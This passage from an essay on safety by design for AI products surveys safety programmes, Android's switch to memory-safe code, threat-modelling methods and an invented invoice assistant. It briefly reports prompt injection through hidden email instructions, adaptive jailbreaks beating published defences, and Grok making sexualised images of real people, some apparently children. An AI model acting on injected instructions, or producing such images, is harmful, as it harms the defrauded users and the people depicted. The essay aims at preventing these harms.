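Several organisations have turned these ideas into programmes that companies can join or use. One comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Its *Safety by Design FAQ* lists three principles: service provider responsibilities, user empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. Under these principles, eSafety asks companies to make named people or teams accountable for user safety, assess risks in advance and "engineer out potential misuse". It also says the burden of safety "should never fall solely upon the user."

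A builder can then fill in an online questionnaire for start-ups or one for larger enterprises. According to eSafety's *Assessment tools*, the questionnaires cover the systems, processes and practices the business has in place, and produce a tailored report with advice. The regulator cannot identify companies from their answers. This probably encourages honesty, but it also means eSafety cannot use the answers to check whether a particular company changed its product or whether harm to its users fell.

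Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, launched a more specific programme with All Tech Is Human in April 2024. Eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have committed to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, to release models only after evaluating them for child safety, and to stop their services from spreading harmful tools.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports each company's progress, none of which Thorn audited. Google said that in 2025 it had found abuse material in datasets before training and reported it to the US clearing house for such cases. Anthropic was still setting up a system to match its data against lists of known abuse images. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, said that human moderators reviewed every item it received. Companies could answer a survey or point to reports they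 had already published, and the paper lists remaining gaps only for those that agreed to a further analysis.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concludes from the first year that the approach "is effective" when companies apply it rigorously. It cites hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content, hundreds of abusive models that platforms removed, and millions of messages meant to deter users. These figures count what companies did and do not measure how much abuse material people still produced. A rise in blocked attempts could come from better filters or from more people trying. Thorn's list of gaps is more informative. For example, Thorn had not yet seen meaningful measures to stop people from using agents to automate sexual extortion. Thorn has since released a protocol with the UK AI Security Institute that adds practices to the original commitments.

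CISA's Secure by Design pledge covers software security in general. Companies that sign it promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals, including ones on security patches, default passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). About 300 companies had signed by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). A security vendor's blog, Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, put the number at 367 in June 2026.

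The pledge is easy to sign because CISA neither enforces it nor verifies that companies keep to it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry executives resisted CISA's original plan, which had firmer commitments. In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed reports from only ten companies, though others may have published theirs elsewhere. Some of the ten described substantial changes. For example, Snowflake, a data storage company, planned to block password-only sign-ins by November 2025, which would protect customers who would never have read a warning about weak passwords.

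Jack Cable, who helped lead the work at CISA, said halfway through the pledge's first year that it had "exceeded expectations", though he had a stake in its success (The Record, *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). No published evaluation appears to compare companies in any of these programmes with similar companies outside them, so their effect on harm is unknown.

Research on related practices is mixed. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of product security certificates, found that products certified to stricter requirements usually had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. But companies that seek strict certificates may already be more careful, and they pay the laboratories that assess them. *The current state of security* (2024), a study of German software companies, found growing adoption of "security by design", but the companies seemed to put more effort into listing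 security requirements than into designing secure systems. A pledge or a questionnaire could easily lead companies to do the same.

### The argument for designing early

The case for addressing safety early in design rests on three premises: early changes cost less, users cannot protect themselves, and structural measures fail less often than guards.

The premise that changes cost more after launch is plausible for the invoice assistant. Before launch, the builder can leave out the right to add payees by asking for a narrower bank connection. After launch, 500 firms will depend on the feature. Some late changes still cost the company little, though, because the people harmed by its waiting were outside the company. Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to commands from programs only after an agent had deleted PocketOS's database.

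Users can protect themselves from some risks but not others, depending on what they can see and how much they know. The owner of a plumbing business can phone a supplier to confirm a bank account number, and can check more reliably than any filter whether the firm ordered new pipes. But the same owner cannot see an instruction that a criminal has hidden in an email for the model to follow. The AI Act accounts for this by requiring providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of a deployer.

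As for structural measures, the ISO standard appeals to engineers' experience without giving failure rates. Software provides some numbers.

### Android's change of programming language

Programs written in C and C++ can contain errors that let them read or write the wrong part of memory, and attackers exploit these errors to take control of devices. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent most such errors by checking how a program uses memory. Around 2019, Google's Android team began to favour these languages for new code, while leaving most of the old code in place.

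Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). The number of these errors fell from 223 to fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025). Vander Stoep (2025) found in *Rust in Android* that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

It may seem odd that the number fell so far when most of the old code was still there. Google's explanation is that people gradually find and fix flaws, so old code has fewer left. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the share of flaws still present after t years is

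e^(−t/λ)

Google's simulation used an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. The share of flaws remaining after five years is e^(−2), or about 0.135, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws than new code. Once programmers stop adding memory errors, the existing ones become rarer without a full rewrite of the system.

These figures are good evidence that a structural change can reduce a class of faults, but the size of the effect is less certain. There was no version of Android that kept to the old languages for comparison. Google was also making its older code safer, and thinks this may have contributed. Its 2024 count of 36 was a full-year estimate based on 27 by September.

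The change also did not reduce other kinds of flaws. Total vulnerabilities fell by about half between 2019 and 2024, but if Google's counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, those unrelated to memory rose from about 70 to about 114.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in 5 million lines, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code. But even if there were ten undiscovered flaws for the one that Google found, the rate for C and C++ would still be more than 400 times higher.

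The single flaw came from "unsafe" Rust, code in which programmers can do things that the language normally forbids. Google fixed it before release. Even without the fix, Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would have made the flaw impossible to exploit because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that programs cannot write to. The flaw got past the structural measure, but a guard would have prevented its exploitation, which is a good argument for having both.

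The Android team also worked faster in Rust. Programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as those in C++, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. The team's choice of which tasks to do in Rust may explain some of the difference, but the figures are evidence against the idea that safer design always slows a team down.

The Android result depends on having a rule that software can check exactly, such as "Never write outside this block of memory." Many of the hazards of AI products need rules like "Never encourage a teenager to hurt herself," which software cannot check exactly. Knowing in advance which hazards to look for is also a problem. Howell (2026), in *Is “Safety by Design” Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, questions whether companies can do what eSafety asks and eliminate harms before they occur.

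### Can a builder remove a hazard from a model?

An engineer has to know where a hazard is to remove it. The gap between two rollers is easy to measure, but a general-purpose language model has no comparable part. Its behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of text, so nobody has a full specification of what it will produce. Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely, and a filter blocks some of those the model still produces. Both are guards, because they leave the model able to produce harmful answers. A company that calls its model safe by design because of them is using the term too loosely.

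Filtering the training data comes closer to removal. But Thorn warns that a model with no abuse images in its training data may still generate them by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult sexual content. A developer can try to keep the two kinds of material apart. Metaphysic told Portnoff and Simpson that it does this with software that detects sexual content with about 95% accuracy, but that its age-estimation tools perform worse.

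Evidence that safeguards work is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, found real progress in training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but said it was often unclear how well current measures prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports doubts about two prominent lines of safety research, which try to understand a model's internal workings or monitor its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention."

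The objection is right about models, but the model is only one part of the product a builder sells. If the bank connection has no command for adding a payee, no money will move, however many times the invoice assistant's model writes one. The builder can also limit the data the model receives. When the assistant drafts a reply to a supplier, the software can give the model only the messages exchanged with that supplier, so an employee's sick note cannot end up in the draft.

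This works because the harm requires a tool or data source that the builder controls. If the conversation itself causes the harm, the builder has much less to remove.

### Companion chatbots for minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character in open-ended conversation, sometimes with children. Parents have sued Character.AI, a well-known companion service, alleging that its chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. Thorn puts chatbots with adult personas that engage children sexually in the same category as apps that make fake nude images, and wants search engines to stop listing them. The builder can't remove the hazard by taking away a tool, because the open-ended conversation is the product.

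A company can stop offering open-ended AI chat to minors. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would do this for users under 18 by late November. Such a ban removes the hazard only for the minors the company recognises. Suppose a service has a million users, including 100,000 minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The check would leave 10,000 minors in open-ended chats and make 45,000 adults prove their age. The product is as hazardous as before for those 10,000 minors, so the service still needs safeguards. Some of the minors it blocks may also move to a less careful service.

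California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, relies mainly on guards and warnings. Since January 2026, companies have had to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors. They must also remind those users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. These reminders are easy to add, but a lonely fourteen-year-old may be the user least able to act on them.

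The AI Act is less useful here. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, but a companion chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because children use it. The duty also will not apply before December 2027.

A builder could make a much safer product for children by letting them choose between replies that its staff had written in advance. Staff could read every possible conversation before release, as they could with a children's book, but few teenagers would accept the product as a companion. With the methods available in late 2026, a builder can't reliably remove the hazards of open-ended conversation while keeping it open-ended. If it wants to call its product safe by design, it should offer minors something narrower and treat the age check that keeps them out of the rest of the product as a guard that will sometimes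 fail.

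## How could others abuse it?

In March 2021, the workplace chat company Slack began to let its users invite people at other companies to connect. Anyone who knew a person's email address could attach a message to an invitation, so a harasser could send abuse to a stranger just by using the feature as Slack had built it. Marketplace's *How to imagine the worst possible use of your product* (2021) reports that the flaw was obvious immediately and that Slack promptly removed custom messages from invitations.

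Slack's fix was good because it removed the hazard rather than adding a filter that harassers could get around. But the company could have made it before launch if someone had asked how an unpleasant person would use the feature. Several methods help builders ask that question, and researchers have measured how well a few of them work.

### Error, misuse and attack

In the Stanford University lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) separates accidents from misuse by who causes the harm. An AI system causes an accident unintentionally, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, while in misuse a person uses AI as a tool to cause harm, as in fraud with faked video. Builders need finer distinctions, because their responsibility also depends on what they could have predicted.

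| Kind of use | Example with the invoice assistant | What the builder should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The assistant pays a genuine invoice | The result |
| Error | The assistant misreads an amount, or the owner approves the wrong one | Making errors rare, visible and cheap to reverse |
| Foreseeable misuse | An owner asks for a summary of what an employee has written about an illness | Designing against it before launch |
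| Deliberate attack | A criminal hides an instruction in an email | Defences against known methods, and a limit on the loss from unknown ones |
| Unpredictable abuse | Something that no careful builder would have thought of | Noticing it, stopping it and preventing a repeat |

The EU's AI Act has a legal definition of the third kind. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that a provider could expect from how people behave or how the system interacts with other software, including other AI. The copy of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which includes this year's amendments, has the same wording.

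The builder sets the product's intended purpose through its advertisements and sales materials as well as its instructions. If the builder of the invoice assistant advertises it with the words "Ask it anything about your business", an owner who asks about an employee's illness may be using it as intended.

The part about other systems covers harm that nobody intends. Suppose a supplier's AI agent resends an unpaid invoice every hour with a new reference number. The invoice assistant might pay every copy. Neither firm has acted dishonestly, but the builder could still have predicted the problem, since suppliers are buying agents too.

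The definition doesn't mention motive, so a common fraud seems to fit it as well as a careless shortcut does. Whether the builder could have foreseen the problem matters more than whether it was a deliberate attack. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, says providers must anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. On that reading, the standard should rise over time, because every widely reported incident makes the next one easier to foresee. These duties probably don't bind the builder of the invoice assistant, so it would use the definition only as a guide.

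A builder that bans a use in its terms still has to consider that use. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that some providers of general-purpose AI already exclude high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. Such a ban may change the intended purpose, but it doesn't make the banned use harder to predict, and if anything it shows that the builder had thought of it.

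Builders are not solely responsible for abuse. A criminal who sends a fake invoice is to blame for the fraud, though the builder is responsible for how easily it works. *AI governance challenges part 2*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that the danger of a general ability such as writing depends on how people use it. It suggests that governments should hold model developers liable for some harms and may also need more capacity for law enforcement, because AI lets small groups run scams that used to take a large organisation.

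### Methods for predicting abuse

Some teams never look for ways their product could be misused. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people who worked on three healthcare AI projects for *Implementing Ethics in AI*. None of the companies had taken any measures against potential misuse. One interviewee, who worked on a tool for detecting social marginalisation, said that it could lead a school to take useless action, "but no one is going to die because of it". The developers could think of ways their systems might affect people badly, but had no method for dealing with those effects. Three projects from 2019 are weak evidence of how common this is today, but the lack of a method is easy to fix.

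**Misuse cases** are the simplest to learn. Software designers often describe a system through use cases, each a sequence of actions that gives a user something of value. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, turn this around. A misuse case is a sequence of actions that results in a loss for the organisation or for someone else with a stake in it, and a mis-actor is the person who starts it. The team works in this order:

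1. List the normal users and what they want from the system, ignoring security.
2. Add the most likely mis-actors and what each would try to do.
3. Look for misuse cases that rely on the system's ordinary functions.

The third step matters because many threats require only the system's normal functions. In Sindre and Opdahl's example of an online shop, a criminal can flood the system just by using them. At this stage the team writes down only what should be impossible and chooses defences later, because otherwise it may settle on the first one it thinks of.

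**Hostile-user profiles** add detail to the mis-actors. Sindre and Opdahl's template has a misuser profile field, which covers whether the misuse is deliberate or accidental, how much skill it needs and whether it needs an insider. They recommend specific names, since a team can infer more about motive from "competitor" than from "attacker". For many AI products, the most useful profile is that of a paying customer, such as the owner who wants to know about an employee's illness.

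**STRIDE**, a Microsoft method named after the initials of six kinds of threat, depends less on imagination. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe its four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The team first draws a diagram of how data moves between users, programs and data stores, and lists its security assumptions. It then matches each part of the diagram with the kinds of threat that can affect it. A user, for example, is open to spoofing and repudiation, while a program is open to all six kinds. For each match, the team goes through a checklist of specific threats and drops those that its assumptions rule out. Finally, it documents the rest, often as misuse cases.

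| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example with the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another user or program | An email that seems to come from the owner |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters an invoice before the assistant pays it |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | A bookkeeper approves a payment and blames the assistant |
| Information disclosure | Seeing private information | A payslip ends up in a draft to a supplier |
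| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Junk invoices delay the real ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Someone who may only read drafts gains the power to approve payments |

STRIDE's categories suit attacks on a system better than abuse by its customers. The owner who asks about an employee's illness has the right to open the mailbox, so a team that used only the checklists could easily miss the problem.

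In *Abusability Testing*, a 2019 conference talk, Soltani, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued for **abusability testing**. MacSurfer, a news site that carried a preview of the talk, describes abusability as the possibility that users could exploit a company's technology to harm others. The closest model is penetration testing, in which a company asks specialists to break into its systems before criminals do. Abusability testers would receive an ordinary account, a harmful goal and a few days to achieve it without breaking in. *Black Mirror Brainstorms* (Bell and PenzeyMoog, 2019) credits the concept to Dan Brown, so Soltani may not have been the first to use the phrase.

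**Consequence scanning** is a group discussion that the British think tank Doteveryone designed for teams that release software often. The team asks what intended and unintended consequences a feature could have, and which it wants to encourage or reduce. It then sorts them by whether it can act on them itself, influence someone else who can, or only monitor them. The discussion covers unintended side effects as well as abuse, but it is easier to do badly than a search for abuse alone because nothing prompts the team to think like a hostile person.

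The psychologist Gary Klein devised the **premortem**, an exercise in which the leader of a project tells the team that the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has heard them all. The leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. People may find it easier to voice a doubt when the leader has asked why the project failed. To adapt the exercise to abuse, the leader can say that the product is in the news because somebody abused it.

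### Misuse cases for the invoice assistant

A nine-person company can work through misuse cases in an afternoon. Suppose the builder of the invoice assistant has adopted the protections from the earlier questions: separate credentials, the $2,000 daily cap and no power to add payees. On busy days, the owner lifts the cap by replying "approve" to an email from the builder.

The normal uses are reading mail, drafting replies, paying known suppliers and lifting the cap. The team then lists four likely sources of misuse: an employee who can open the shared mailbox, a supplier already on the list of payees, an owner curious about staff, and an outsider who knows only the firm's email address.

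The third step produces the worst case, because an employee who can open the mailbox can also reply from it. If the employee colludes with someone at a supplier, the supplier sends an inflated invoice, the builder emails the owner for permission to lift the cap, and the employee replies "approve". The average client could lose the $40,000 it keeps in its account, even though every part of the system works as designed.

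Sindre and Opdahl suggest ranking misuse cases by multiplying the likelihood of each by the loss it would cause, then comparing the result with the cost of prevention. The team's estimates for all 500 clients together, which are as invented as the product, are these:

| Rank | Misuse case | Incidents a month | Loss each time | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee lifts the cap in the owner's name | 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
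| 2 | An owner searches an employee's messages for private matters | 5 | Loss of privacy | No figure |
| 3 | A known supplier bills twice for the same work | 12 | $500 | $6,000 |
| 4 | An outsider floods the mailbox and real invoices go unpaid | 1 | $300 in late fees | $300 |

The harm in the second case can't be measured in dollars, so a strict ranking by expected loss would put it last, even though the employee never agreed to use the product and cannot make the information private again. The team has to rank this case by judgement. It should also record its reasons, because there will be pressure to move the case down the list, since owners rather than employees pay for the product.

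The estimates are rough. If employees lift the cap half as often as the team thinks, the expected loss falls to $5,000, which is less than the expected loss from double billing. The first case still deserves attention first because it is easy to prevent. Sindre and Opdahl's template includes the assumptions behind each misuse case, and a team can prevent the misuse by making one of them false. Here the assumption is that a reply from the owner's address comes from the owner.

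The product will therefore stop accepting approval by email. The owner will instead lift the cap in the bank's app, which will take about two logins a month.

Sindre and Opdahl also recommend repeating the analysis once the team has chosen its defences, since attackers will look for another opening. In the invoice assistant, the chosen defence only moves the weakness from the builder's email to the bank's login page. The bank sends password reset messages to the same shared mailbox, so the employee could reset the password and log in as the owner. The bank's app must also require something that only the owner has, such as the owner's phone.

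The method can also show that a feature is not worth including. If a minor feature makes a serious misuse possible, the team also has to build protection against that misuse, and may do better to drop the feature. Sindre and Opdahl had tried their method only on small examples, and said it still needed testing in industry.

### What STRIDE users miss

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. Over three years, teams of three to five students analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, and the work counted towards their grades. Two security experts checked the results in the first two years, and one did in the third.

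The experts counted the correct threats, the incorrect ones and those the team had overlooked. From these they calculated two scores:

precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + overlooked)

One team, for example, reported 18 correct threats and 3 incorrect ones, and missed 44. Its precision was 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86, and its recall was 18 ÷ 62, or 0.29. Across the ten teams of the first two years, average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. In the third year, four teams analysed a larger version of the system that already had some security controls, and their scores were slightly lower, at 0.76 and 0.31. Most of the threats that STRIDE users listed were real, but they missed about two thirds of the threats they should have found.

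Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Spending longer on the task did not reliably help. The students didn't find the method hard and seemed unaware of how much they had missed, but teams that rated the search for threats as more difficult tended to find more. A builder whose team finishes quickly and feels confident should probably ask someone else to check for missed threats.

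The method also took the teams about 33 minutes of work for each correct threat, or roughly twice that with the paperwork. Experienced staff might do better, though the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had no more than two hours.

This study measured the ideas listed, so it offers only a hint about designs. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE, and the later ones were more thorough. At first, no team had defined how the system would verify that a customer was genuine. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords and sessions that end after a set time. But there were only four teams, and they might have improved on a second attempt even without STRIDE. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) is part of later research comparing versions of STRIDE, which can help a team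 choose a version but can't show whether STRIDE is better than no method.

### A field study in New York

The best evidence that threat modelling changes what people do comes from the organisation that defends New York City's government against cyberattacks. *The Battle for New York* reports that in 2017 Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a method called Center of Gravity to 25 of the organisation's 67 staff. Users of this method identify the asset their work most depends on, list what that asset needs to function, ask what could take each of those things away, and plan defences. None of the 25 had applied threat modelling before.

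Each person attended a one-hour class and then applied the method to their own job in an individual session averaging 37 minutes. Together they proposed 147 defences. They reported that 33% were new, 31% improved on something the city already had, and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders judged 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately.

The researchers then followed what happened. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said they had put at least one of their defences into practice. After 120 days, the organisation had introduced eight new categories of controls, and the researchers could measure the results of three:

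- Staff installed 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring, and these revealed 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- A second login step, which the city tried on 80 accounts, stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- The city paid outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours, and they found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which staff then repaired.

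This study therefore measured ideas listed, designs changed and a proxy for harm avoided. The five accounts are the strongest result, because the new login step stopped the attackers. The 541 attempts are harder to interpret. The city's lead sensor engineer said that any of them could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody knows how many would have.

The study also had no comparison group. The staff volunteered, received individual attention from an instructor and had managers who wanted to act on the results, any of which could have helped as much as the method did. Many of the defences were standard ones that the city could have bought or copied from a list. Stevens and colleagues consider this a finding, because the city lacked those defences even though it already followed the relevant security standards.

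For a product builder, the main difference is that New York was defending its own systems. Its staff did not have to ask how customers might use a product against other people, or whether to give up revenue to prevent that misuse.

### The premortem and the 30% figure

Advice on premortems often includes the claim that the exercise makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Klein made the claim in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article and credited it to 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington.

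The original paper, *Back to the Future*, supports a weaker claim. In the study, people explained events that were either past or future, and either certain or uncertain to happen. Setting an event in the past made little difference, but certainty made a large one. People gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, for events they took as certain.

The experiment counted the ideas people listed and compared kinds of explanation. It did not check predictions against what later happened, and a longer explanation can contain more wrong reasons as well as more right ones, so the result is no reason to expect 30% fewer surprises. It still gives a leader some reason to say "the project has failed" instead of "what might go wrong?", because the first wording makes the failure certain.

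### Software that suggests harms

People who build prototypes with language models often work alone and quickly, with no security specialist. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for them. As they write instructions for a model, a symbol warns of possible risks. Clicking on it opens a panel with news reports about related incidents and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. The user can then explore and edit a larger map of uses, the people affected and the harms to each. The paper's example is a simple English-to-French translator, which its maker might assume could not hurt anyone.

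In a study with 42 people who build such prototypes, participants became better at identifying possible harms on their own after using the tool. This result is based on the harms they listed, so it doesn't show whether anyone later changed a product or whether those harms were the ones that would have occurred.

Such a tool is cheap and can help a tired team notice people it has forgotten. But a model's suggestions may well lean towards harms that people have already written about, and a long list of plausible harms can make the few that matter hard to find. Scandariato and colleagues found a similar problem with STRIDE's checklists, which would have produced an average of 214 threats per team if teams had applied them to every part of their diagrams. The builder of the invoice assistant could use such a tool after making its own list, to see what it had left out, but would still have to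 rank the harms itself.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, asking Grok to edit them into sexualised images. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

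This abuse was very easy to predict. Apps that make fake nude images had existed for years, and people already used X to harass strangers. There had also been specific warnings. In August 2025, after xAI released an image tool with a "Spicy" setting, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked US regulators to investigate it.

Writing misuse cases would have exposed the problem within minutes. The ordinary function is "edit the photograph in this post", and the mis-actor is anyone who wants to humiliate the person in it. The designers could have let people edit only photographs they had posted themselves, but abusers could have got around that by saving a picture and reposting it. Refusing all edits to real people's bodies and clothing would have been safer, though it would also have blocked some harmless uses, such as trying on a jacket.

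On 9 January, X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then abuse the feature, but those who paid could do as much harm with it as before. On 14 January it said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reported in February that its journalists could still get Grok to produce sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

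Regulators responded within weeks, which is unusually quick for regulators. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general began one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. But most of the images in the campaign group's estimate existed before any of these investigations began.

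Better prediction would probably have changed little, since outsiders had predicted the abuse five months earlier. Slack faced a smaller problem of the same kind and removed the hazardous part within days. Methods for foreseeing abuse help a builder that wants to know how its product could be abused and is willing to give something up to prevent it.

### Does foresight find only familiar abuse?

A list of threats comes from what the people who wrote it have seen or read, so a team that relies on it may be prepared for past attacks but miss new ones. The research does little to answer this objection. Scandariato and colleagues scored their teams against a catalogue of known threats, so a new kind of attack that everyone missed would not have lowered any team's recall.

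But the same study shows that familiar threats are worth checking for, because the students missed about two thirds of those that applied even with the catalogue in front of them. The defences that helped New York were also familiar, as were the abuses of Slack and Grok. A builder that dealt with every known abuse of products like its own would be ahead of many companies with far more money.

Some attackers will still find new methods, especially once they can study the defences. Stamos describes 2025 research in which staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

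This is a good reason to keep some protections that don't depend on predicting the attack. The $2,000 cap limits the loss from a fraud that nobody has invented yet. Monitoring can pick up an unusual pattern of payments before anyone understands it. The list should also change over time. Sindre and Opdahl describe a company that chose a cheap defence because an attack seemed unlikely, after which someone published detailed instructions for the attack. If the company had recorded the misuse case, it could raise its estimate of the risk, find the parts of the design that depended on the old estimate, and reconsider the more expensive defences it had already listed.

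### Does a list of abuses help abusers?

If published instructions can make an attack much more likely, as this example suggests, a builder that publishes its misuse cases might cause some of the abuse it was trying to prevent.

The risk depends on the level of detail. A dishonest employee learns very little from "An employee might approve a payment in the owner's name", and an honest owner who reads it may check who can open the mailbox. A tested sequence of steps against a named product is riskier. Stevens and colleagues chose about the right level of detail. They described New York's new defences in general terms and left out the specific threats, so that nobody could use the paper to attack the city again.

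Secrecy also protects less than builders tend to hope. On X, anyone could see other people's requests to Grok and copy them. Stamos counts more than 5,200 models on Hugging Face labelled as altered so that they no longer tend to refuse harmful requests. Determined abusers learn from one another, but the people who need a warning, such as clients, parents and the makers of similar products, may not hear of a danger unless the builder discloses it.

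A builder does not have to publish its working list of possible abuses. The team can keep the detailed version to itself, share the relevant parts with people who can fix something, and tell the public about the general danger. The timing of a warning also matters. The builder of the invoice assistant should move approvals out of email before warning its clients that an employee could have used emailed approvals to empty the account.

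## Which limits would you accept if you distrusted yourself?

The misuse cases for the invoice assistant covered employees, owners, suppliers and outsiders, but not the company that makes it. If that company becomes desperate for money, it could raise every client's payment cap to stop the complaints, or sell what it has learned from 500 mailboxes. The self-distrust question is which limits the company would want on itself before that happens.

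The answer usually involves self-binding, which means making it hard or impossible to reverse your own decision later. A builder that writes "We will never sell your data" on its website has barely bound itself, because it can delete the sentence.

### Three similar ideas

A builder that distrusts its users limits what they can do with its product. The $2,000 cap on daily payments is one such limit because it restricts a dishonest employee. It also restricts the builder, but only if the builder can't raise the cap alone.

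The philosopher John Rawls proposed a test of fairness in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. A builder that tried this would protect the employee whose sick notes are in the shared mailbox, because the builder might turn out to be that employee. But Rawls assumed that people would keep to the rules they chose. A builder answering the self-distrust question knows its place but doubts whether it will keep to the rules it chooses.

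The self-distrust question matters most where no one else has written and enforces a rule. For example, probably no law prevents the builder of the invoice assistant from loosening a cap it chose for itself.

### From Hume's knaves to Ulysses

Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave", with no aim except private interest. He admitted it was strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" but "false in fact", and argued that this happens because people behave worse in groups. A sense of honour restrains someone acting alone, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever helps the party. Majority voting can then keep the honest members' views from showing in the group's decisions. In a company of nine, five people who care only about the next funding round can win every vote, and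 the company will act as if the other four agreed.

The American founders read Hume closely. Alexander Hamilton took the line about knaves directly from Hume's essay, according to the National Constitution Center. James Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Since officials aren't angels either, he wanted each branch of government to have both the power and a selfish reason to resist the others.

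Social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) examines how people restrain themselves. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. For Elster, binding oneself requires changing something in the outside world to make the later choice harder, so a firm resolution doesn't count. The wax matters as much as the rope, because the crew must not hear Ulysses when he orders them to untie him.

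Elster later became more sceptical about applying the idea of self-binding to constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he took seriously a historian's objection that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. The same may be true of companies. Founders who write a strict limit just before selling most of their shares are mainly binding the buyer. The limit may still protect clients, but it is weak evidence of the founders' humility.

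### Brockman and Sutskever's warning to Musk

In September 2017, Elon Musk was negotiating with OpenAI's other founders over a new for-profit company. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Musk had said he did not want that control, but they feared he would keep it once the company made progress. They called it a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

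OpenAI published the emails during its dispute with Musk, so it had a reason to select ones that favoured its side. They do include Musk's own proposal for the board. He would appoint four directors through his investment round, and Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman would have three seats. Musk expected the board to grow to about sixteen, which would reduce his share of the votes to 25%. But adding a director would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two could block a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority if he changed his mind about giving up control.

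Musk had also argued that his colleagues' greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual. Their objection is a useful warning for small firms whose founders think a threat to resign will keep everyone honest.

Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had not pressed the issue of control earlier because they expected a good financial return in two or three years. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over.

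### Saunders's principles and Buterin's test

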